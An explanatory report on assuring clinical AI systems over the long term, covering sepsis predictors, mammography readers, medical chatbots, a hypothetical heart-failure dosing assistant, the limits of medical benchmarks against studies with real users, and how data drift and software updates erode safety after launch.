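# Assuring the Long-Term Safety of Clinical AI: Evidence Beyond Benchmarks

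## What does it mean to assure a clinical AI system over the long term?

A clinical AI system is software that uses machine learning to inform, direct or carry out part of a patient's care. The system includes the trained model, the written instructions given to it (prompts), the records and devices that supply its data, the screen or chat window through which people use it, and the safeguards around it. Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence that others can check, that such a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

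Clinical AI systems are already common. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had cleared more than 1,200 AI-enabled tools. Much of the published evidence comes from one-time tests. Handler also cites a review of more than 500 studies in which nearly half tested models on exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. Hospitals may run a system for years while the patients, staff and software all change, and long-term assurance means keeping confidence in the system justified throughout that time.

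### Four kinds of system

Clinical AI systems differ in how directly their output affects the patient. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary of an FDA discussion paper, describes a range from purely informational outputs, such as a risk score, to actions, such as prescribing a drug.

Risk predictors are at the informational end. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every 15 minutes it turns data from the patient's record into a score between 0 and 100, and a score above the hospital's chosen threshold sets off an alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic told them that 731 hospitals were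 using version 2 in August 2025.

Image readers look for disease in scans and photographs. Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gives each screening mammogram a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer. Kroese (2025), writing for the company in *AI can act as your second reader for breast cancer screening programmes*, put its share of breast screening at over 60% in Denmark and roughly 25% in Sweden.

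OpenEvidence is a language-model chatbot that doctors consult about diagnosis and treatment. The company counted about 18 million consultations by US health professionals in December 2025. By April 2026 its count was almost 27 million clinical encounters, and about 65% of US doctors were using the tool, according to the NBC News story quoted in beSpacific's *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool*.

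Agents go further and take steps themselves. In Utah, a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. It confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history, checks a pharmacy database and prepares the renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported in August 2026 that the programme covered 191 common drugs and that doctors were still reviewing the AI's decisions. The company plans to reduce that review to a 10% sample in the next phase.

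### An invented example: the heart-failure assistant

One hypothetical system will serve as an example throughout. It is invented: no company sells it and no patient has used it.

In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. Diuretics (water tablets) make the kidneys pass more of that fluid. Too low a dose leaves the patient breathless and possibly in hospital, while too high a dose can cause dehydration, low blood pressure and kidney damage. The right dose changes with diet, illness and other drugs, so a dose that suited the patient at the last clinic visit may be wrong a month later.

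The invented assistant works between visits. A small company built it on a foundation model, a general-purpose language model from a larger company. Each morning it messages patients to ask about their weight, breathing and ankle swelling, and reads their latest blood tests from the hospital record. It then suggests keeping the diuretic dose, moving it one step up or down, or calling the clinic that day. At launch, a nurse approves every dose change before the patient sees it. The hospital hopes eventually to send small changes straight to patients.

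The closest real counterpart is ADVOCATE, a programme of the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). In September 2026 ARPA-H named three teams that will build patient-facing agents for heart failure. They must submit a package for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their contracts. One team, Updoc, plans to separate the conversation from the clinical authority by having rules written by clinicians check every action the language model proposes before it is carried out.

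### The terms of a safety claim

A claim that the assistant is safe needs an intended use, meaning the task, users, patients and setting for which the claim holds. The assistant's intended use might be to suggest one-step diuretic changes for adults with diagnosed heart failure who already take the drug, live at home, and attend a clinic whose nurses check each suggestion. That use would not cover a patient on dialysis or a hospital with no nurse to check the suggestions. BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high risk clinical care* (2026) quotes ADVOCATE's manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, as saying that "you need an intended use for your technology", which he gave as part of the reason for concentrating on heart failure.

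The claim must also define the harm that should never happen, or happen only rarely. Serious harm here means death, lasting injury, or a condition that needs treatment to prevent either. Kidney failure that needs hospital treatment counts, but an afternoon of dizziness after a dose increase does not. Diuretics sometimes cause serious harm under ordinary care too, so "acceptably safe" cannot mean that it never occurs. The claim therefore has to specify how often serious harm may occur, and what that rate is compared with.

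A benchmark measures a model at one point in time, using a fixed, reusable set of test items and a scoring rule. A prominent example is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) identifies direct comparison as the main attraction of benchmarks, since every model is tested on the same data with the same metrics. But the further a test is from the situation of use, the harder it is to see how a system will fail, the computer scientist Deborah Raji argued in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* A model could answer every exam question about diuretics correctly and still recommend the wrong dose because the patient's bathroom scale stands on a carpet and gives the wrong weight.

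### Measures of accuracy

Four measures recur in this field. Suppose 40 of 1,000 hospital patients develop sepsis, and a risk predictor raises an alert for 24 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, is 24/40, or 60%. It raises no alert for 797 of the 960 patients without sepsis. Its specificity, the share of unaffected patients it correctly does not flag, is 797/960, or 83%.

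The other 163 unaffected patients set off false alarms. Staff therefore see 187 alerts, of which 24 are right. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 24/187, or about 13%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients developed sepsis, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would drop to about 7%. Staff would find the tool much worse, even though the model had not changed.

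Calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each, about 20 of them should develop the condition. If only 10 do, the model overstates the risk twofold. A poorly calibrated model can still score well on another common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would make it understate risk twofold but wouldn't change its AUROC.

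For the heart-failure assistant, someone first has to decide what counts as a case. A case could be a patient who needs to speak to the clinic today. Sensitivity would then be the share of these patients whom the assistant tells to call, and each unnecessary call it prompts would lower the positive predictive value. Judging whether a dose change was right is harder, because two cardiologists may disagree.

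### Why safety belongs to a system in a setting

Wong and colleagues studied version 2 of the Epic model across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past records. They compared the sites using the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score that caught 60% of cases | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
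|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

At Michigan, Emory's threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases. Oregon had a lower specificity than MetroHealth, but its alerts were more often correct because sepsis was over three times as common there. For some patients, the model could help only if a blood test was done quickly enough. Its scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory.

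This has happened with other products too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on running Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 sites in England's National Health Service, without affecting care. The incoming data differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold had to be reset.

People are part of the setting too. A few months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce stated on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. At that stage a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request, so the record describes the AI and the practitioner together. Fierce Healthcare reported that over the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. When a first doctor asked for more information,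 a second reviewed the request. In 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate, and in the other 3% neither did. The sample was small, the doctors worked for Doctronic, and a request for more information is not evidence that a patient would have come to harm. Still, removing routine review creates a different system, to which the earlier safety record may not apply.

### What "long-term" adds

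A safety claim at launch covers one version of a system, used by its first users under present conditions. Extending that claim over years means, first, that an unchanged system must cope with a changing world. Suppose cardiologists adopt a new heart drug that also makes patients pass more water. The assistant's old dosing pattern could then be too strong, even though its software has no fault. Such changes are one form of drift.

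However, the software rarely stays the same, and an update that is better on average can still be worse for particular patients. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Of 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the older version gave the top score to 642 and the newer one to 689. But the newer version also gave the top score to 963 of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had recalled and found free of cancer, up from 774. Among 200 interval cancers, which come to light after a screening examination that did not lead to a diagnosis, the number with a top score barely changed, from 90 to 89, but 24 cancers had lost the top score and 23 others had gained it.

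Users also change over time. Handler describes studies in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even when they could have detected the error, and research that raised concerns that users become less vigilant after prolonged use. The nurse who checks the heart-failure assistant's suggestions may read each one closely in the first month but approve them at a glance by the twentieth.

Some harms take time to appear. A screening programme cannot calculate its sensitivity on the day of screening, because nobody yet knows which cancers it missed. In figures from the Copenhagen region presented by Vejborg (2026), radiologists found 791 cancers at screening, and another 327 surfaced months or years later as interval cancers. The radiologists' sensitivity was therefore 791/1,118, or 70.8%.

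The same delay affects the best trials. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of screening with Transpara, enrolled nearly 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, so the AI-supported programme was not meaningfully worse by the trial's margin. This is strong evidence about a late harm, but it was published in January 2026. The maker was by then offering a newer version of Transpara than the one in the trial, with a clinical release that Larsen and colleagues date to December 2024.

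Harm can also build up gradually. If the heart-failure assistant keeps a patient's dose slightly too high for a year, the patient's kidneys may deteriorate, yet a reviewer who read any single day's message might find nothing wrong.

### Who needs convincing

Five parties need convincing, and each has a different decision to make. The developer decides whether to release a system and, later, whether to change it. The regulator decides whether the developer may market it for a stated use, and on what conditions. The hospital decides whether to switch it on for its own patients, where to set the thresholds, who answers the alerts and when to switch it off. The clinician decides whether to act on one output for one patient. A nurse shown a suggested dose needs to know whether to trust that suggestion, and the system's average performance over thousands of patients only partly helps. The patient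 decides whether to use the system, what to tell it and whether to follow its advice, usually with less information than the other four.

In practice these decisions can differ, as they did in Utah. The state's AI office approved the Doctronic pilot under a law that lets it temporarily waive other rules. Members of the state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news and called for a halt, citing side effects and drug interactions, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), described the state's task as judging whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief". That is a narrower question than whether the tool will stay safe for years without a doctor checking it. The FDA's position is also unsettled. Federal law traditionally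 governs medical technology while the states govern medical practice, and Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of medical practice. They would not tell the Associated Press, ABC News' source, whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

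## What do medical benchmarks measure, and how well do they predict performance with real users?

Benchmark scores are usually the first evidence anyone has about a medical language model, because developers publish them at release, before a hospital has any results from its own patients. Their value to the hospital depends on how closely the test resembles the work the model will do there, and on how much the user affects the results.

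### How three benchmarks work

MedQA, the multiple-choice licensing exam, is the simplest of the three. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and a human candidate needs about 60% to pass. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4% in a comparison published in June 2026, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. With scores this close to 100%, MedQA can hardly distinguish the leading models any more.

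HealthBench, built by OpenAI, uses rubrics instead of fixed answers. A rubric lists what a good reply should or should not contain. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional. The model under test writes the next reply, and another language model checks it against criteria that physicians wrote. In a conversation about sudden breathlessness, a rubric might give points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and deduct them for suggesting an extra diuretic tablet. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest score in the June 2026 comparison, 88.0%. HealthBench is closer to a chatbot's work than an exam is, but the test ends after one reply. According to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the rubrics also reward exhaustive, cautious replies, which suit an advice line better than a doctor's assistant.

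MedHELM is a suite of 37 existing and new benchmarks. It covers 121 tasks in medical work, from a list checked by 29 clinicians, and has at least one benchmark for each of the 22 groups into which the tasks are sorted. The tasks include suggesting diagnoses, writing notes, answering patients' messages and assigning billing codes. Where an item has a single right answer, the model must match it. For free text, a jury of three language models rates accuracy, completeness and clarity. In the published comparison of nine models from 2024 and early 2025, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini came top, each winning 66% of its head-to-head comparisons. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89 out of 1 for patient communication, but only from 0.53 to 0.63 for administration.

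Model graders make large benchmark suites affordable, but they also make errors. On 56 answers, the MedHELM jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, and the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.43. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three newer models judge the same pairs of answers as specialist physicians. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 tended to favour its own answers. The rankings from a jury of all three models had almost no correlation with the physicians' (−0.07).

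### What happened when people used the models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether such scores predict how well large language models (LLMs) work for the public. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life. They revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right course of action, using a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

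The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups could chat with a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the conditions behind that choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

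| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a model as for people with one. The two groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care.

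Some of the loss occurred before the models answered. Users often left things out, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. More was lost after the models answered. They suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right, and the conditions on users' final lists were right hardly more often, at 39%. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

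MedQA scores did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models' scores on them were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulations in which a language model played the patient did not predict the human results well either.

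The experiment has limits. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out an illness, and a frightened patient might behave differently. The scoring favoured long lists because one matching condition was enough, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. The data date from August to October 2024, so the models were old by the time the paper appeared in February 2026.

### Do newer models do better?

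Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment exactly with newer models. The closest study is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to one of five chatbots, assigned at random and all running on Google's Gemini. One let the user steer the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, while the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Those four were on average 28% more accurate, measured by how often the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one from the user's own clinician. Accuracy did not differ significantly between following a doctor's standard questions (78%) and letting the chatbot choose its own (72%).

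Better interviewing can therefore recover some of the information that users leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it, so they did not test the loss that occurs when users interpret the list. Their accuracy figures also come only from the 1,228 users who reported a clinician's diagnosis.

Other recent tests used written cases without real users and still found serious errors. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which the advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases suited to home care. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that in borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's advice became less urgent when relatives or friends in the description played down the symptoms. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage,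 and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three made major safety errors, particularly in acute cases.

### Dividing up the gap

The 61-point drop from 95% to 34% has several causes, which need different remedies. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) uses the Bean experiment to estimate how much each contributes. The paper argues that a benchmark predicts performance in use only when certain assumptions hold, and it divides these into two kinds.

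Task assumptions are about the conversation, such as that patients' messages resemble the benchmark's questions, or that a single question and answer is enough. Researchers can check these by comparing the benchmark with a sample of real conversations. Outcome assumptions are about what follows, such as that the patient acts on the answer, or that a favourable measure means better care. Researchers cannot test these from conversations alone and need to study what people do. Outcome assumptions can also fail when the users are professionals. In a trial by Abaluck and colleagues, health workers liked the AI-assisted notes but did not get better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

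Raman and colleagues write the gap as a sum. If R_B is performance on the benchmark and R_D is performance in deployment, then approximately:

R_D − R_B = Σ Γₐ

Each Γₐ is the change that occurs when one assumption, a, no longer holds. Starting from the benchmark, they dropped one assumption at a time:

| Condition | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written case, single message | 95% | |
| Patient-written description, single message | 83% | 12 points |
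| Patient-written description, full conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Condition named by the user at the end | 34% | 30 points |

The first two drops, which total 31 points, come from task assumptions, and the last 30 points come from outcome assumptions. If this breakdown is right, a more realistic benchmark could reveal about half of the total drop in advance, but finding the rest would take experiments with people.

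The 12-point drop overlaps with what *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls the "preformulation gap". Most tests begin after someone has put the patient's problem into words. Doctors do much of that work when they take a history. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new outpatients.

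The size of each drop depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the models had scored 90% in full conversations with doctors, a figure invented for illustration. Switching to conversations first would then have lowered the score by 5 points, and switching to patients' own words would have lowered it by another 26. The total is still 31 points, but patients' wording now looks like the main problem instead of the smaller one. The order matters because a long conversation does little harm when the person typing knows which symptoms matter, and more when they do not.

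Raman and colleagues point out that the order of the two task steps does not affect their total, but moving the outcome step would change it. In their sequence, users' accuracy was 34%, which is 53% of the models' 64% accuracy in conversation. Applying that 53% first, to the models' original 95%, gives about 50%. In this order, users' decisions account for about 45 points of the drop and the conversation for about 16. The even split between task and outcome is therefore only a rough guide, and Raman and colleagues present it as an illustration from a single study.

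Raman and colleagues propose a BenchmarkCard, a form that a benchmark's makers fill in once. It records who wrote the items, whether each item contains all the necessary information, whether the test uses one message or several, and who makes the final decision. A hospital then marks which of these conditions hold for its own use. A MedQA card would fit the heart-failure assistant badly, because patients write the messages and may leave things out, the exchange continues for months, and a nurse makes the decision. The hospital would first test the assistant on a sample of real messages, then study what nurses and patients did with the assistant's suggestions. Raman and colleagues expect the first step to cost little, since it needs only a small sample. No one yet knows whether such cards would improve decisions.

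### Exam scores and clinical work

Bean and colleagues could compare only three models. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) gathered 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies and tested how well benchmark scores predicted the results. MedQA was the best predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. MedQA's average correlation with other medical benchmarks was higher, at 0.81. MedQA was worse at predicting how well models communicated with patients, managed their care overall or extracted information from clinical text.

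The 0.59 probably overstates how well MedQA predicts performance in real care. Most of the "clinical" evaluations used written cases, quizzes or board exams, and two-thirds were multiple choice, so the figure largely measures how closely MedQA agrees with other exams. The models also ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o, and ranking models that far apart is easier than choosing between several that all score above 90%.

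BRIDGE, a benchmark from the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, uses text from health records, case reports and consultations between patients and physicians. It covers 14 specialties and nine languages. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reported that the best of 95 models scored 44.8%, although it had scored as high as 92 on medical exams. A model can do very well on tidy exam cases and still struggle with the text clinicians write every day. However, the two scores measure different things, and some BRIDGE tasks, such as assigning billing codes, have little bearing on patient safety. In MedHELM, models also did poorly at assigning billing codes and at calculating medical values from patient notes. A system that adjusts doses to a patient's kidney function needs to do such calculations correctly.

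### Construct validity and contamination

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a maths test full of difficult vocabulary might mostly measure reading. The concept comes from psychological testing. In the position paper *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should check the construct validity of medical benchmarks empirically. They tested several popular benchmarks against real clinical data and reported significant gaps in their validity.

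Experiments at Microsoft Research show one way in which a test can lack construct validity. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, gave six models multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, each pairing a short case with an image such as a scan or a photograph of the skin. They then altered the questions:

- **Removing the image.** GPT-5's score fell from 81% to 68% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 87% to 83% on questions from *JAMA*. Many of the *JAMA* questions apparently needed no image.
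- **Removing an essential image.** On 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone, GPT-5 still scored 38% without the image. Random guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o scored just 3%, because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the safest response.
- **Reordering the answers.** Without the image, GPT-5 fell from 38% to 32%. With it, the score rose slightly, from 66% to 71%.
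- **Replacing the wrong answers.** When irrelevant options from other questions took their place, GPT-5 fell to 20% without the image. The original options had evidently been giving clues. With the image, its score rose to 91%.
- **Swapping the image.** In 40 questions, the researchers substituted an image that made a previously wrong answer correct. GPT-5 fell from 83% to 52%.

These results suggest that part of the models' scores came from shortcuts. They do not show that the models ignored the images, since reordering the answers did not lower their scores when the image was present. Some of the substitute images may simply have been harder to read. Gu and colleagues also found that newer models did modestly better under these stricter conditions.

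Another problem is contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers are in a model's training data, so the model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Public benchmarks such as MedQA are especially vulnerable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) assessed 56 medical benchmarks against a 46-item checklist and found widespread contamination risks that the benchmarks' developers had done nothing to reduce. Many of the benchmarks also lacked adequate tests of robustness and of a model's ability to recognise its own uncertainty.

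Developers can reduce contamination by writing new questions or by keeping the test private, as MedHELM's team does with 14 of its datasets, but outsiders cannot inspect the questions in a private test. An uncontaminated test can still lack construct validity. Bean and colleagues wrote their scenarios from scratch, yet the models' scores on them poorly predicted how well people would do using the same models.

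### A disputed comparison

The results of medical chatbot comparisons depend heavily on the choice of questions and judges, as a dispute over general-purpose and specialized tools shows. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026) compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products made for clinicians. On MedQA, all three general models scored higher than OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate (88.4%). They also led on HealthBench and on 100 real questions from clinicians, where physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them.

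| System | HealthBench | Physicians' mean rating on real questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The first version of the paper did not include the physicians' ratings. In that version, an OpenAI model graded the answers to OpenAI's own benchmark, and an OpenAI model was among the top performers. A peer reviewer objected to this circularity and to the risk of contamination. The reviewer also noted that the researchers had queried the clinical products through a web browser but the general models through a programming interface, which can change the answers. Vishwanath and colleagues responded by using graders from three companies and adding the real questions. All 12 physicians on the panel ranked the general models above the clinical products.

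Spichak (2026) reported in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the companies rejected the results. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had earlier asked for access to its system for a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stood by the study and said they had disclosed relevant interests as the journal required. UpToDate criticised the small sample, which others could not reproduce because the full set of real questions was not public. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher outside the study, thought the physicians' ratings were among the study's most compelling evidence but suggested that the general models' fluency gave them an advantage.

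Feng and colleagues found the opposite. They asked 149 physicians, matched by specialty, to compare pairs of anonymous answers to 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points above its loss rate, while GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points below its own. OpenEvidence helped plan and carry out the data collection, and paid the physicians.

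In each study, the real questions came from users of the kind of system that was rated higher. Vishwanath and colleagues took their questions from a GPT-based tool at the hospital system NYU Langone, and people may learn to ask a tool the questions it answers well. This does not fully explain the results, because physicians in the second study also preferred OpenEvidence on questions from HealthBench, though by a smaller margin, while model graders in the first study had placed it far behind on that benchmark. The studies also used different model versions and samples, so neither establishes which kind of system is better. Both relied on physicians' or models' ratings of written answers and did not track patient outcomes.

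### Selecting candidates or justifying deployment

Benchmarks are still useful because they are cheap and developers can rerun them after every update, which they cannot do with slower studies. Benchmarks can also expose a bad system before it reaches patients. Three small open models scored between 0.01 and 0.09 out of 1 on MedHELM's medical calculation benchmark, which is reason enough not to use them to calculate doses. Medical benchmarks also provide information that general ones do not. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked at the 86th percentile on general tests but the 44th on MedHELM. The tests are also becoming more realistic. Twelve of MedHELM's new benchmarks use health records, and Feng and colleagues have published their physicians' questions for others to use.

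*Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that benchmarks should only help to find candidate models, never justify deployment. It cites systems that did well on past data but failed in practice, and others that helped patients despite modest benchmark scores. A strict cut-off could therefore reject useful systems. So a very low score is a better reason to drop a model than a two-point lead is to choose one.

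The case for "never" is strongest when a patient has to describe a problem or someone has to act on the answer, since that is where Bean and colleagues found the losses. It is weaker for a narrow job such as copying a test result from a note, where the benchmark and the real task can be almost identical. The heart-failure assistant's job is broader. Its developer could use benchmarks to choose a foundation model and to check each new version for obvious faults, but the hospital would not know how often patients report the wrong weight or nurses approve the wrong dose.

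## Why can a system that was safe at launch become unsafe later?

Data drift and software updates can make a clinical AI system less safe even if its users behave as they did at launch. A system that helps patients changes their outcomes, which can mislead anyone who later uses those outcomes to check or retrain it.

### Three kinds of change in the data

A predictive model takes inputs, x, such as blood tests or the pixels of a scan, and estimates an outcome, y, such as whether the patient has cancer. P(x) describes how common each combination of inputs is, P(y) is how often the outcome occurs, and P(y|x) is how often it occurs among patients with the same inputs. Training fits the model to P(y|x) in past records. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines one type of drift for each of these three quantities.

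Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. A new scanner can cause it and make a model less reliable, because models are most reliable on images that resemble their training data. (If the scanner also changes what a particular texture means, P(y|x) changes too.) A software update to an existing scanner can have the same effect. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that changed the sharpness of mammograms. The difference was hardly visible, but an AI reader began to recall several times as many women. Such updates are routine. The audit covered 498 UK machines of seven models, and machines of the same model were running between two and seven different software versions. *The impact of updated imaging software* reports that after an update to ultrasound software, some breast cancer AI models still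 worked well and others did poorly.

Label shift occurs when the share of patients with a disease, P(y), changes but the distribution of inputs among patients with the disease and among those without it, P(x|y), stays the same. In an epidemic, for example, infected patients may look just like earlier ones, but there are many more of them.

A new treatment guideline can cause concept shift, which is a change in P(y|x). Suppose guidelines recommend a new heart-failure drug that halves hospital admissions. An older model would then predict twice the actual risk of admission for patients with the same weight gain and blood results. Guidelines can also redefine a disease, so that the same test results lead to a different diagnosis.

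### What happens when a disease becomes rarer

As in the earlier sepsis example, a fall in prevalence alone lowers the positive predictive value. If a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, its positive predictive value falls from 50% to about 16%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
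| Correct alerts | 90 | 18 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 16% |

The model is unchanged, but five out of six alerts are now false. The direct harm is small, since there are fewer cases to miss, but staff may start to ignore the alerts. If an epidemic instead raised prevalence to 20%, the positive predictive value would reach 69%, but the model would miss 20 patients per 1,000 instead of 10.

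Predicted risks go wrong as well. Suppose the model correctly gave a patient a 30% risk when prevalence was 10%. The patient's odds, meaning the chance of having the disease divided by the chance of not having it, were 0.30/0.70. If prevalence falls to 2% and P(x|y) stays the same, Bayes' rule gives the odds for a new patient with identical inputs:

new odds = (0.30/0.70) × (0.02/0.98) / (0.10/0.90) ≈ 0.079

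The patient's risk is now about 7%, but the model still predicts 30%. Label shift therefore changes P(y|x) too. Everyone's odds fall by the same factor, so the AUROC does not change, and a hospital that tracked only AUROC would miss the problem. Guan and colleagues found that seven models for predicting acute kidney injury ranked patients about equally well over nine years while their calibration deteriorated.

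Fixed thresholds can fail in the same way. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports the figures behind the reset of Google's threshold in London. The researchers had chosen the original threshold using mammograms from 2016. On live cases in 2023, the model separated cancers from normal images as well as before (AUROC 0.98). But at that threshold it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After the reset, the model's recall rates were 6.7% and 10%.

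### The history of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. When COVID-19 arrived, hospitals cancelled routine operations and their remaining patients were sicker. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The daily number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses said they were getting too many. The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

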